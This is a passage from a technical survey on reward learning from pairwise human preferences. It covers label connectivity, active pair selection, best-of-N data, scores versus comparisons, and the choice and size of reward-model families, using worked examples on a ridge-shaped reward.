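where $\Sigma_P$ averages the products of the feature differences over the compared pairs and $\Sigma_Q$ is the covariance of the features over the states. Suppose the compared states differ in $x_1$ as much as random pairs do, but only a tenth as much in $x_2$. The connectivity is then 0.02, and learning the weight of $x_2$ takes about 100 times as many labels as with random pairs. The weight of $x_1$ is as easy to learn as before.

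### From connectivity to accuracy

A reward model can only order a pair wrongly if its error in the reward difference is at least as large as the true difference. Pukdee and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - D\,\frac{\mathrm{Comp}(\mathcal{H}, \delta)}{k^2 \lambda}\right].$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second is an upper bound on the share of pairs on which the error reaches $k$. $D$ is a constant. $\mathrm{Comp}$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of labels increases. The theorem requires the true reward to be in $\mathcal{H}$ and training to find the best fit.

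The bound is loose even when the error is known. On the ridge, a fraction $(1 - k/2)^2$ of random pairs have a margin of at least $k$. If the centred error is 0.1, the mean squared error of a reward difference is 0.02, so the bound becomes $(1-k/2)^2 - 0.02/k^2$. This is at most 52%, reached at $k \approx 0.37$, whereas the actual accuracy would be about 95% if the errors at different states were independent and normally distributed.

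The bound also overstates how many more labels are needed when connectivity is poor. $\mathrm{Comp}$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a typical model, so halving $\lambda$ quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guarantee, whereas in the linear example it only doubles the number needed for the worst weight.

### Testing margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested both parts of the bound in the 16-item simulation described earlier. To change the margins, they replaced each item's reward with its rank, rescaled so that neighbouring items differed by 0.125. This kept the order the same but widened the smallest margins. With few labels, a network trained on the ranks was substantially more accurate, mainly on pairs that had been close, and the gap in accuracy narrowed as labels were added. This confirms that margins matter, but the rescaling isn't a way to collect better labels,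 since nobody can change how much people prefer one state to another.

They then changed how the pairs were drawn. They drew the rejected item with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$ and adjusted the distribution of preferred items so that the true reward $r^*$ under the Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. A negative $\alpha$ gives *easy negatives*, which are rejected items with low rewards, and a positive $\alpha$ gives *hard negatives*, which are rejected items with high rewards.

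| $\alpha$ | Rejected items | Estimated connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Very easy | 0.033 |
| −4 | Easy | 0.957 |
| −0.5 | Slightly easy | 3.967 |
| 0 | Uniform | 3.280 |
| 4 | Hard | 0.489 |
| 16 | Very hard | 0.006 |

(The values exceed 2 probably because the calculation counts each pair in both orders.) Both extremes concentrate the comparisons on a few items. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Connectivity describes the two functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may be unrelated to both. Connectivity also does not measure margins.

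Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true reward by different factors and chose the rejected items to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity at every scale, but it improved accuracy only when the rewards were large, because only then did connectivity limit accuracy. When the rewards were small, the answers were too close to random for better pairs to help.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets of preferences between language-model responses, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. A separate reward model supplied the test labels.

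| Training set | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which is consistent with its pairs covering more of the test distribution. UltraFeedback did best and had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, but PKU-SafeRLHF did better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margins, coverage and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets.

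The connectivity values are also suspicious. In this version of the definition, training and test pairs from the same distribution have a connectivity of 1, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is below 0.001. With thousands of embedding dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue may mostly reflect directions that a finite sample barely covers. This should be less of a problem with only a few state coordinates.

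### Random pairs and near neighbours on the square

Comparisons between near neighbours on the unit square barely reveal broad errors in the reward model, even though each answer is highly informative about the difference between the two rewards. Neighbours have similar rewards. On the ridge, two states 0.1 apart differ in reward by at most 0.4, so people choose the better one at most 60% of the time.

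Suppose the learned reward is off by a wave along $x_1$. The visible part of this error is the mean squared error in the reward differences of the labelled pairs, divided by the variance of the error over the square. For pairs at distance $\varepsilon$ in random directions and a wave of length $\ell$, it is about $2\big(1 - J_0(2\pi\varepsilon/\ell)\big)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, if we ignore the edges of the square. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives:

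| Error in the learned reward | Random pairs | Neighbours 0.1 apart | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side too high, the other too low ($\ell = 2$) | 2 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Two waves across the square ($\ell = 0.5$) | 2 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| Five waves across the square ($\ell = 0.2$) | 2 | 2.61 | 2.30 |

Neighbouring pairs carry about 40 times less information about the broad tilt. Their answers are more evenly split, but this makes up for only about 15% of the loss, so learning the tilt would still take around 35 times as many labels. Comparing only neighbours is also inefficient for a finite list. If people compare only adjacent cells of a 10-by-10 grid, the connectivity is 0.054.

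Pairs of neighbouring points are slightly better than random pairs for learning fine ripples. An equal mix of the two has about half the connectivity of random pairs alone, but it improves the fine detail. With few labels, the broad shape usually matters more than the fine detail, so random pairs across the whole square are a strong default.

### Picking the best of several candidates

Another way to get clearer labels is to generate $N$ candidates, pick the best and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the reward that the Bradley–Terry loss learns from such pairs, assuming the best candidate is always chosen correctly. In the simplest version, the rejected option is an independent draw from the same source as the candidates. The learned reward for a state is then the logarithm of the ratio between how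 often best-of-$N$ selection produces that state and how often the source does.

On the ridge, a share $r/2$ of states are worse than a state with true reward $r$, so the learned reward is

$$\hat r = (N - 1)\log\frac{r}{2}$$

plus a constant. The order is right, but the shape is not. The learned gap between states with rewards 2 and 1 is the same as the gap between 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward falls without limit towards the edges. This is harmless for an agent that just picks the highest state, but it can mislead one that has to weigh gambles.

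A larger $N$ widens the learned margins but concentrates the comparisons on the best items. When Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off with simulated rewards, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy with few labels. With 8,192 or more labels, $N = 2$ was at least as accurate as the larger values, and at 131,072 labels it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the reversal to lost connectivity. But a finite list with uniform candidates keeps a connectivity of about 1 even when every comparison involves the best item, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from answers that are too predictable to show how much two items differ.

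On prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$, but required twice as many generated responses. Finding the best of 16 candidates through pairwise comparisons takes 15 answers, so the 2,048 labels would take 30,720 answers, compared with 8,192 for $N = 2$. The larger $N$ therefore reduces human effort only if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance or a program does the choosing. In this experiment, the larger $N$ never became worse than the smaller one.

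The source of the candidates also affects the margins. In the formula for the ridge, the learned gap between two states grows with the share of candidates whose reward lies between theirs. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend generating more candidates with rewards between those of the options the model most needs to tell apart. On a safety data set, accuracy improved when they added low-scoring responses and fell substantially when they added high-scoring ones.

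### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

*Active learning* uses the labels collected so far to choose which pairs to label next. A program keeps a pool of unlabelled pairs, scores them with the current reward model, asks people to label the highest-scoring ones, and updates the model with their answers. The methods differ mainly in how they score the pairs.

The simplest rule picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. This is uncertainty or entropy sampling, and it can't tell a learner's ignorance from a real tie. Suppose the learner considers two ridges equally likely, one with its crest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and the other with its crest at 0.7. Here are three pairs it might ask about:

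| Values of $x_1$ in the pair | First state preferred if the crest is at 0.5 | First state preferred if it is at 0.7 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2, with different $x_2$ | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.594 and 0.606 | 51% | 49% | 0.0004 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 69% | 31% | 0.107 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for all three pairs, so entropy sampling ranks them equally. Another common rule is to choose pairs where predictions of the winning state differ, usually across several separately trained networks. This excludes the first pair but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because the two ridges predict different winners in both.

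*Expected information* does separate them. For a pair $q$, an answer $y$ and unknown reward parameters $\theta$, it is

$$H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid q, \theta)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty of the answer in bits. The first term is high if the learner can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward. This favours questions that the learner can't answer but people can. Calculating it requires a set of plausible reward models, which is easy to obtain for a linear reward but harder for a network.

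*Optimal design* comes from classical statistics. The version that Shen and colleagues recommend, D-optimality, picks the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix given earlier. Maximising this determinant minimises the volume of the region in which the weights plausibly lie. If $M$ is the information collected so far, the value of adding a pair with feature difference $v$ is approximately

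$$p(1-p)\; v^\top M^{-1} v.$$

The second factor is the variance of the model's estimate of the reward difference, so the rule favors pairs for which this estimate is uncertain and an answer can make it more precise. For a neural network, Shen and colleagues use the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features.

Finding the exact best set of pairs is impractical when the pool is large. Shen and colleagues instead give each pair a weight, calculate the slope of the determinant with respect to each weight when the whole pool is included, and take the pairs with the largest slopes. This is fast, but it scores the pairs separately, so it can select several near-duplicates in one batch.

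### How much active selection saves

Shen and colleagues first illustrated their methods on a two-dimensional reward with two peaks, at $(-2.5, -2.5)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$. In each of four rounds, they used a small network to choose 200 pairs from 1,000 random points. D-optimal selection chose varied pairs and often compared several points with the same one. Entropy sampling chose pairs with similar rewards, and choosing pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward kept returning to extreme values. The example shows which pairs each rule chooses, but it is a poor test of learning the peaks because the points came from a standard normal distribution, and only about two in a thousand were as far from the centre as the peaks.

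They then tested eight selection methods on responses from three older language models, with a separate reward model as the labeller. D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels learned fastest and varied least between runs. Both worked better with batches of 125 labels than with larger ones, because the model could update more often. Comparing responses to different prompts improved every method, especially entropy sampling. This makes sense, since comparisons within a prompt don't directly link the rewards of different prompts.

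For simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, made expected information practical for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their method, PreferenceEKF, doesn't track the uncertainty in every weight. It restricts the weights to

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*,$$

where $z$ has only 200 numbers. A short initial training run supplies the starting weights $\theta_*$ and the matrix $A$, whose columns are the main directions in which the weights moved. The method then keeps a mean and a covariance for $z$. After each label, an extended Kalman filter approximates the prediction by a straight line around the current mean, shifts the mean in proportion to the prediction error, and reduces the covariance. Drawing random values of $z$ gives as many plausible reward models as the selection rule needs.

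Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 tasks. Each run used 60 labels from a simulated Bradley–Terry labeller, each comparing two 50-step segments, and was repeated with 12 seeds. On average across the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the other methods, with both active and random selection of pairs. Expected information was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods; entropy and disagreement each did worse than random for at least one.

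The 60 labels don't include those for the initial training run, although Zhou and Biyik report that random directions also work well without that run. The better predictions didn't lead to clearly better behaviour, since policies trained on each active method's reward performed about equally well, close to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted preferences well on labels from many people.

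Noise limits how much any selection rule can reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose only the position of the ridge's crest is unknown. Without noise, each answer can halve the possible range, so 10 chosen pairs locate the crest as precisely as about 1,000 random ones. With Bradley–Terry noise, the best pair has its midpoint at the crest and provides 16 units of information about the position, compared with about 6.9 for a random pair. Choosing the best pair every time therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of only 2.3, and would require already knowing where the crest is.

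The factor is larger for a linear reward with small slopes. Comparing opposite corners of the square provides six times as much information about the two weights as comparing random states. But if the true reward is the ridge, all four corners have a reward of zero, so people would pick each corner half the time and the learner would never discover the crest. Active selection chooses pairs using a model that may be wrong, so it can avoid the pairs that would reveal the error.

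*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the best rule depends on the noise. In simulations with finite lists, entropy sampling recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise, but at the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated rewards apart relative to their uncertainty did better. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices did little harm to the rankings.

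Their proof that the ranking converges to the truth relies on choosing some pairs at random. This also makes sense in a continuous space, because random pairs continue to sample every region. A test set should consist entirely of random pairs from the states that matter. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from educational testing that adaptively chosen comparisons can make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

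### Finding the best state

An agent that only needs to find the best state doesn't have to learn the reward everywhere. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* estimates the reward and its uncertainty at every state, usually with a Gaussian process, and compares the state it currently estimates to be best with another that might plausibly be better. It stops requesting comparisons in a region once that region is clearly worse.

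The one-dimensional grid from earlier shows why this saves labels. Of its 16 cells, the two next to the crest are equally good, and reward falls by 0.25 with each cell further away. Suppose we compare every other cell with a top cell until the majority has a 95% chance of being right. The cells closest to the top need about 170 labels each, the next ones about 43, and those at the edges only 5. The total is a little over 500, compared with the 6,144 labels it took to learn the whole surface to a centred error of 0.10 on the same grid.

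In two dimensions there are 16 such rows, so the same calculation gives a little over 8,000 labels instead of 98,304. In both cases, finding the top takes about a twelfth as many labels, and an agent that goes to the middle of a top cell has a regret of 0.125. The calculation assumes that we already have a top cell to compare with, which is optimistic. It also tests every cell separately, whereas a method that assumes a smooth reward can use fewer labels by ruling out whole regions at once.

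Knowing the reward function's shape saves far more labels. If the crest's position is the only unknown and the learner already knows roughly where it is, about 64 well-chosen noisy labels reduce average regret to 0.1.

Choosing pairs mostly near the highest-reward states makes the reward model inaccurate everywhere else. It may score two distant states as bad without reliably ranking one below the other. That doesn't matter to an agent that can reach the highest-reward states, but if an obstacle later blocks them, the agent has to choose among states that people hardly compared. A reward model used in changing environments therefore needs pairs from the whole space.

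### When scores are better than comparisons

All of this assumes that people compare states, but they could also score them. Suppose a score equals the true reward plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$, in the same units as the Bradley–Terry rewards. A linear model with $p$ weights then has a squared centred error of about

$$\frac{p\,s^2}{N} \quad \text{after } N \text{ scores}, \qquad \frac{2p}{N} \quad \text{after } N \text{ comparisons of random pairs}.$$

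A score is therefore more informative than a comparison if $s$ is below $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. This limit is large compared with the rewards on the ridge, which all lie between 0 and 2.

A natural value for $s$ is 1.28, the standard deviation of a standard Gumbel distribution. The Bradley–Terry model describes exactly how people would choose if they formed an impression of each state with independent error from this distribution and picked the state with the higher impression. If they could report those impressions as numbers, one score would be worth about 1.2 comparisons and would require looking at only one state instead of two.

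But people often can't report them faithfully, as the earlier studies of circle areas and legal documents showed. Scores also depend on each person's idea of what counts as zero and how far apart the numbers should be.

A pairwise loss can remove differences in the zero point without throwing away the scores. Let $e_i = \hat r(x_i) - s_i$ be the model's error on the $i$th of $n$ scores from one person, and let $\bar e$ be the average error. Then

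$$\sum_{i<j}\big[(\hat r(x_i) - \hat r(x_j)) - (s_i - s_j)\big]^2 = n\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2.$$

Fitting all the differences between one person's scores is thus the same as fitting the scores after removing that person's average error. Suppose people's zero points vary with a standard deviation of 1, their other errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person scores 10 random states. Fitting the raw scores takes about 4.5 times as many scores as fitting the differences to reach the same accuracy. If everyone uses the same zero point, the pairwise loss has no such advantage. It also discards the absolute level of the reward, which an agent may need when episodes differ in length.

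If people also stretch or bend the scale, even the differences between their scores are unreliable, and it is safer to keep only the order by converting the scores into wins and losses. The converted data still contain the scoring mistakes. Asking for comparisons directly avoids these mistakes when people compare more accurately than they score. A small pilot can settle the choice by having the same people score and compare the same states, then checking which method better predicts new comparisons for the same labelling time.

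## Choosing the form and size of the reward model

The same labels give different rewards depending on which family of functions the learner fits to them. For states with one to ten coordinates, the main candidates are a weighted sum of chosen features, a Gaussian process, a decision tree and a fully connected network. The rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. For a model with $p$ free coefficients and $N$ labels, noise adds about $2p/N$ to the squared centred error. This comes on top of any error that remains because no function in the family matches the true reward. For the ridge:

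| Reward model | Free coefficients | Error with unlimited labels | Error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the two coordinates | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic in the two coordinates | 5 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Tree that cuts $x_1$ into eight equal strips | 7 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Grid of 64 square cells | 63 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ReLU network with two hidden units | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that the tree already has the right strips and that training has found the ridge's fold. The network has nine weights, but only five combinations of them affect reward differences near the true ridge.

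### Weighted sums of features

The simplest family is $\hat r(x) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(x)$, with features $\phi_k$ chosen in advance. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, describe fitting it as ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. The loss is convex, so the random seed doesn't matter, and a laptop finds the weights in seconds. Beyond the labelled states, a linear reward keeps its slope and a quadratic one keeps curving, so both can assign enormous rewards to states far from the data.

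This family needs the fewest labels when a few features can reproduce the true reward. A quadratic has $d(d+3)/2$ coefficients, which is 14 in four dimensions and 65 in ten. Reducing the noise error to 0.1 therefore takes about 2,800 labels in four dimensions and 13,000 in ten.

A model family that can't fit the reward exactly can still lead to good choices. The best quadratic fit to the ridge has its maximum exactly at the crest, so an agent that follows it has no regret, even though the fit's centred error never falls below 0.14. If the crest were at 0.7, the best quadratic would peak at about 0.71, and the regret would be 0.06. A quadratic fails if the reward has two separate peaks, but for a reward with a single peak it is a simple baseline that a network ought to beat before anyone trusts the network.

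### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that the rewards of any set of states follow a joint normal distribution, whose covariances come from a formula called the kernel. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\theta\|x - x'\|^2} - e^{-\theta\|x - \bar x\|^2 - \theta\|x' - \bar x\|^2}.$$

The first term makes nearby states have similar rewards, and $\theta$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The second term fixes the reward of an arbitrary anchor state $\bar x$ at zero, because comparisons can't determine the zero point.

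Between labelled states the estimate is a smooth surface, so it rounds off the ridge's crest. Far from all labelled states the estimate returns to zero, the anchor's reward, and its uncertainty is high. It therefore makes sense to use a state known to be bad as the anchor. Regions without labels then get the same estimated reward as a bad state, so an agent has no reason to go there.

Assuming the reward is smooth saves labels if the reward changes little within the kernel's range. If the range is a quarter of the space's width, the model has about 16 separate patches to learn in two dimensions, 256 in four and a million in ten. Giving each coordinate its own range helps when some coordinates hardly affect the reward.

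Bıyık and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with a linear model in two simulated tasks, one with four features and one with two. They used each model to select its own training questions, up to 200, and ran each experiment five times. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the linear model's accuracy varied widely, depending on how well a linear function fit that reward.

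They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot controlled the speed and angle of its shot, and each person had given the targets different scores. A linear reward over a rectangle is always highest at a corner, so the linear model could never favour a medium shot.

| Model, after 15 labels per person | Accuracy on new pairs | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
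|---|---|---|
| Linear, chosen pairs | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen pairs | 74% | 6.9 |

Each person answered only five test questions, so each model's accuracy comes from 50 answers, and the difference between 62% and 74% is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence. The two models with the same accuracy produced clearly different shots, because a linear reward can order many pairs correctly and still lead the robot to choose a shot at a corner of the space.

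The main drawback is the computing time and memory required. Each label adds two states, so the covariance matrix for $N$ labels has $2N$ rows and columns. It takes up 32 megabytes for 1,000 labels and 3.2 gigabytes for 10,000. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* notes that inverting the matrix takes cubic time, so ten times as many labels require a thousand times as much computation. It replaces the inversion with a neural network that makes a prediction in linear time, and reports accuracy competitive with existing methods on two benchmark datasets. With up to a few thousand labels and few coordinates, an ordinary Gaussian process is practical, and its uncertainty estimates are useful for choosing the next pair to label.

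### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the space using tests such as "is the altitude below 50?" and gives every state in the same final box, or leaf, the same reward, so the reward changes only in jumps at the edges of leaves. Beyond the labelled states, the reward keeps the value of the outermost leaf, so it can't grow without limit as it can with a linear model. A tree needs few labels if the true reward consists of thresholds on a few coordinates. It fits steady slopes badly, and it would need a staircase of small boxes to fit a ridge that ran diagonally across the square.

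In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) fit trees to comparisons of whole flight paths. They first give each path a total score with a Bradley–Terry fit. Each leaf's reward is then an average of these scores, weighted by the fraction of each path's time spent in that leaf. They grow the tree by adding whichever split most reduces the number of comparisons it orders wrongly, then remove splits that contribute too little.

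They compared these trees with a network in three simulated aircraft tasks. A program labelled 1,000 pairs without error, using 200 flight paths described by 30 features. They repeated each run ten times. The table shows the median loss in true reward from using the learned reward, on a scale where 0 is as good as training on the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

| Task | Network | Tree that splits to reduce wrong labels | Tree that splits to reduce variance |
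|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase it above a safe altitude | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees lagged most in the first task, where the true reward was linear. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the reward becomes less linear, but say this needs more experiments. The network also usually stayed ahead when they reduced the number of labels or added errors, though often by less.

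The tree performs worse, but people can read it. One tree for the chase task had 17 leaves and captured the altitude limit of 50 precisely. It missed the ideal distance of 20 because its lowest split on distance was at 43.3. One leaf contained a single time step, at a distance of more than 73, and had a high reward only because the rest of that flight was good. This is a false peak like the one in the corner of the square, but here people can find it by reading the tree.

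The features made the task easier for both models. Engineers helped to choose the 30 features, and each true reward used a subset of them, according to *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up with the same features. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) criticises the need for such hand-made features and for regrowing the tree at every update. It proposes trees that gradient descent can train directly.

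Sun and colleagues offer another way to use trees, or any standard classifier. They train it to separate preferred options from rejected ones, ignoring which options were paired, and use its score as the reward. For random pairs on the ridge, the classifier's log-odds would span a range of 1.86 instead of 2 and keep the right order. If most answers are close to even, this method takes about as many labels as the Bradley–Terry fit. But it fails if people only compare near neighbours, because every state then wins about half of its comparisons, whether it is near the crest or the edge.

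### Too small and too large

A network that is too small can't represent the reward, however many labels it is trained on. With a single hidden unit aligned with $x_1$, for example, the learned reward is flat on one side of a line and slopes on the other, which reduces the centred error on the ridge only from 0.58 to about 0.48. A network that is too large can fit the noise in the labels. Even the true ridge contradicts about 35% of Bradley–Terry labels, so a network that fits all of 1,000 labels must distort its reward surface to match about 350 that contradict the true reward.

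Luo and colleagues put bounds on both errors for ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$. Apart from logarithms and constants, their bounds on the excess loss are

$$\text{noise} \sim \frac{WD}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{misfit} \sim (WD)^{-2\beta/d}.$$

Both depend only on the product of width and depth, so the bounds don't favour any particular shape of network. Luo and colleagues choose deep and narrow networks because the number of weights grows like $W^2 D$. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. The theorem prescribes

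$$W = 114\,(\lfloor\beta\rfloor + 1)^2\, d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor + 1}, \qquad D = 21\,(\lfloor\beta\rfloor + 1)^2\, M \lceil \log_2(8M) \rceil, \qquad M = N^{d/(2d+4\beta)},$$

where $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ is $\beta$ rounded down. The width doesn't depend on the number of labels.

Luo and colleagues recommend these formulas to practitioners, but the constants come from the proof and lead to impractical networks, like the one with 1,470 layers calculated earlier. If $\beta$ rises from just below 1 to exactly 1 in two dimensions, the width increases eightfold and the depth fourfold, although a smoother reward should be easier to represent. Only the slow growth with the number of labels is a plausible guide. In two dimensions with $\beta = 1$, the depth roughly doubles when the number of labels increases sixteenfold.

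### An experiment with network sizes

Luo and colleagues tested how network size affects regret by training networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. As in their test of ambiguous labels, they used a sine-wave reward, ten-dimensional states and 16,384 training labels, but this time they didn't add ambiguity. They used another 8,192 samples for evaluation during training and 16,384 for the final test, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each size.

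Regret fell at first as the networks became wider and deeper, then levelled off over a broad range of sizes, and rose again for larger networks. The same happened with normally distributed noise in place of the logistic kind, and with two other wavy rewards. Luo and colleagues conclude that people don't need to know the reward's smoothness to choose a workable size. (They put the largest network at about 20 million parameters, but a fully connected network of width 4,096 and depth 13 would have about 200 million by their own formula.)

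The experiment supports the trade-off between the two errors but doesn't test the network sizes given by the theorem. For $\beta$ just below 1, the theorem's formula gives about 10,800 layers of 1,140 units here, and no tested network had more than 13 layers.

Ten coordinates is also not low-dimensional in the usual sense, and yet this reward is simpler than most functions of ten coordinates. It is

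$$r^*(s) = 2\sin\Big(4\sum_i w_i \sin(s_i)\Big),$$

with random weights $w_i$, so it depends on a single weighted sum. Over most of the states that sum takes the sine through about two full waves. A network that finds the right sum has only a one-dimensional curve left to learn. The broad range of good sizes may therefore not carry over to a reward that varies independently in many directions.

The label count was also fixed, so the experiment can't show how the best size changes with the number of labels. Bewley and colleagues varied the number of labels but used only one network size, three layers of 256 units. In one to three dimensions, varying both takes little compute. A network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,500 weights, so each training run is short. A pilot with three sizes, three label counts and five seeds would need only 45 such runs on simulated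 labels.

The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a network is too large. Bewley and colleagues' network had about 140,000 weights for 1,000 labels, yet using it led to nearly the same performance as using the true reward. If every weight counted as a free coefficient, the rule of thumb would predict a very poor fit. But gradient descent learns some shapes much earlier than others, so it doesn't use all of the network's flexibility at once.

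### Smooth shapes first, sharp ones late

Neural networks learn broad shapes before narrow ones, a tendency known as *spectral bias*. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points of a curve. The curve was a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency wave. When the researchers randomly nudged the trained weights, the high frequencies broke down first.

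Part of their explanation is that sharp features require large weights, and gradient descent increases them only gradually. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that for very wide two-layer networks, the time to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that other training algorithms, such as L-BFGS, also learn low frequencies first, so gradient descent isn't the only cause.

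The ridge is easy for such a network despite its sharp crest. It is a sum of waves along $x_1$:

$$r^*(x) = 1 - \frac{8}{\pi^2}\Big(\cos 2\pi x_1 + \frac{\cos 6\pi x_1}{9} + \frac{\cos 10\pi x_1}{25} + \dots\Big).$$

The first wave alone has a centred error of 0.07. It puts the crest in the right place, but the crest is rounded and has a height of 1.81 instead of 2. A penalty in a strip 0.02 wide would be much harder to learn. Half a wave fits into the strip at frequency 25, which would take 625 times as long to learn as frequency 1 if the $k^2$ rule holds. Until the network learns that frequency, it may reward states inside the strip almost as highly as their neighbours, and an agent may cross the strip.

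These studies fitted networks to known values rather than comparisons, but networks probably learn in the same order from preferences over random pairs. When most answers are close to 50–50, the excess Bradley–Terry loss is about a quarter of the squared centred error, so training on many such labels resembles ordinary curve fitting. With pairs of near neighbours, an error of a given size and frequency $k$ should add to the loss in proportion to $k^2$, as long as its wavelength is long compared with the distance between the two states. This would cancel the network's bias toward low frequencies, so it would no longer learn the broad shape first, which is another reason to include random pairs.

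Spectral bias, a network's bias towards smooth functions, also helps against noise. Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the correct answers in a handwritten-digit task. The network's error on the clean answers was lowest after about 200 training steps, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Random mistakes in preference labels likewise push the reward up or down at scattered states, so a large network can give a good reward if training stops before it fits those mistakes. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers have proposed spectral bias as an explanation for why networks generalise without explicit penalties on complexity.

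### Fourier features and false ripples

If the reward really has sharp features, changing the inputs can speed up learning. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, pass each input point through a set of waves before it reaches the network:

$$x \mapsto \big(\cos 2\pi b_1^\top x,\ \sin 2\pi b_1^\top x,\ \dots,\ \cos 2\pi b_m^\top x,\ \sin 2\pi b_m^\top x\big).$$

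A common choice is to draw the vectors $b_j$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small, all the waves are long and the network still tends to learn smooth functions. A large $\sigma$ gives the network short waves from the start, so it can learn sharp features quickly. Tancik and colleagues explain this by treating very wide networks as kernel methods. In their theory, $\sigma$ plays much the same role as $\theta$ in the Gaussian process.

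Their evidence comes from regression tasks in computer vision and graphics. In reinforcement learning, researchers have used Fourier features in value functions, which predict future reward, for two opposite purposes. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, use them to learn sharp changes in value sooner, and report state-of-the-art results in difficult control tasks with a fraction of the computation. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) mostly uses a small $\sigma$ to keep the value function smooth, and finds that 0.001 is a good default across its tasks with numerical states. It also shows one grid world where an ordinary fit blurs important differences in value and a larger $\sigma$ would help. None of these tasks involves comparisons, so the benefit of Fourier features for reward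 models is a conjecture.

There is a clear danger when labels are scarce, because each additional wave is another coefficient that noise can distort. Suppose a model on the unit square fits every wave up to some highest frequency, with no penalty on complexity. The rule of thumb then gives these errors for the ridge:

| Highest frequency | Number of waves | Error with unlimited labels | Error with 1,000 labels | Error with 100,000 labels |
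|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
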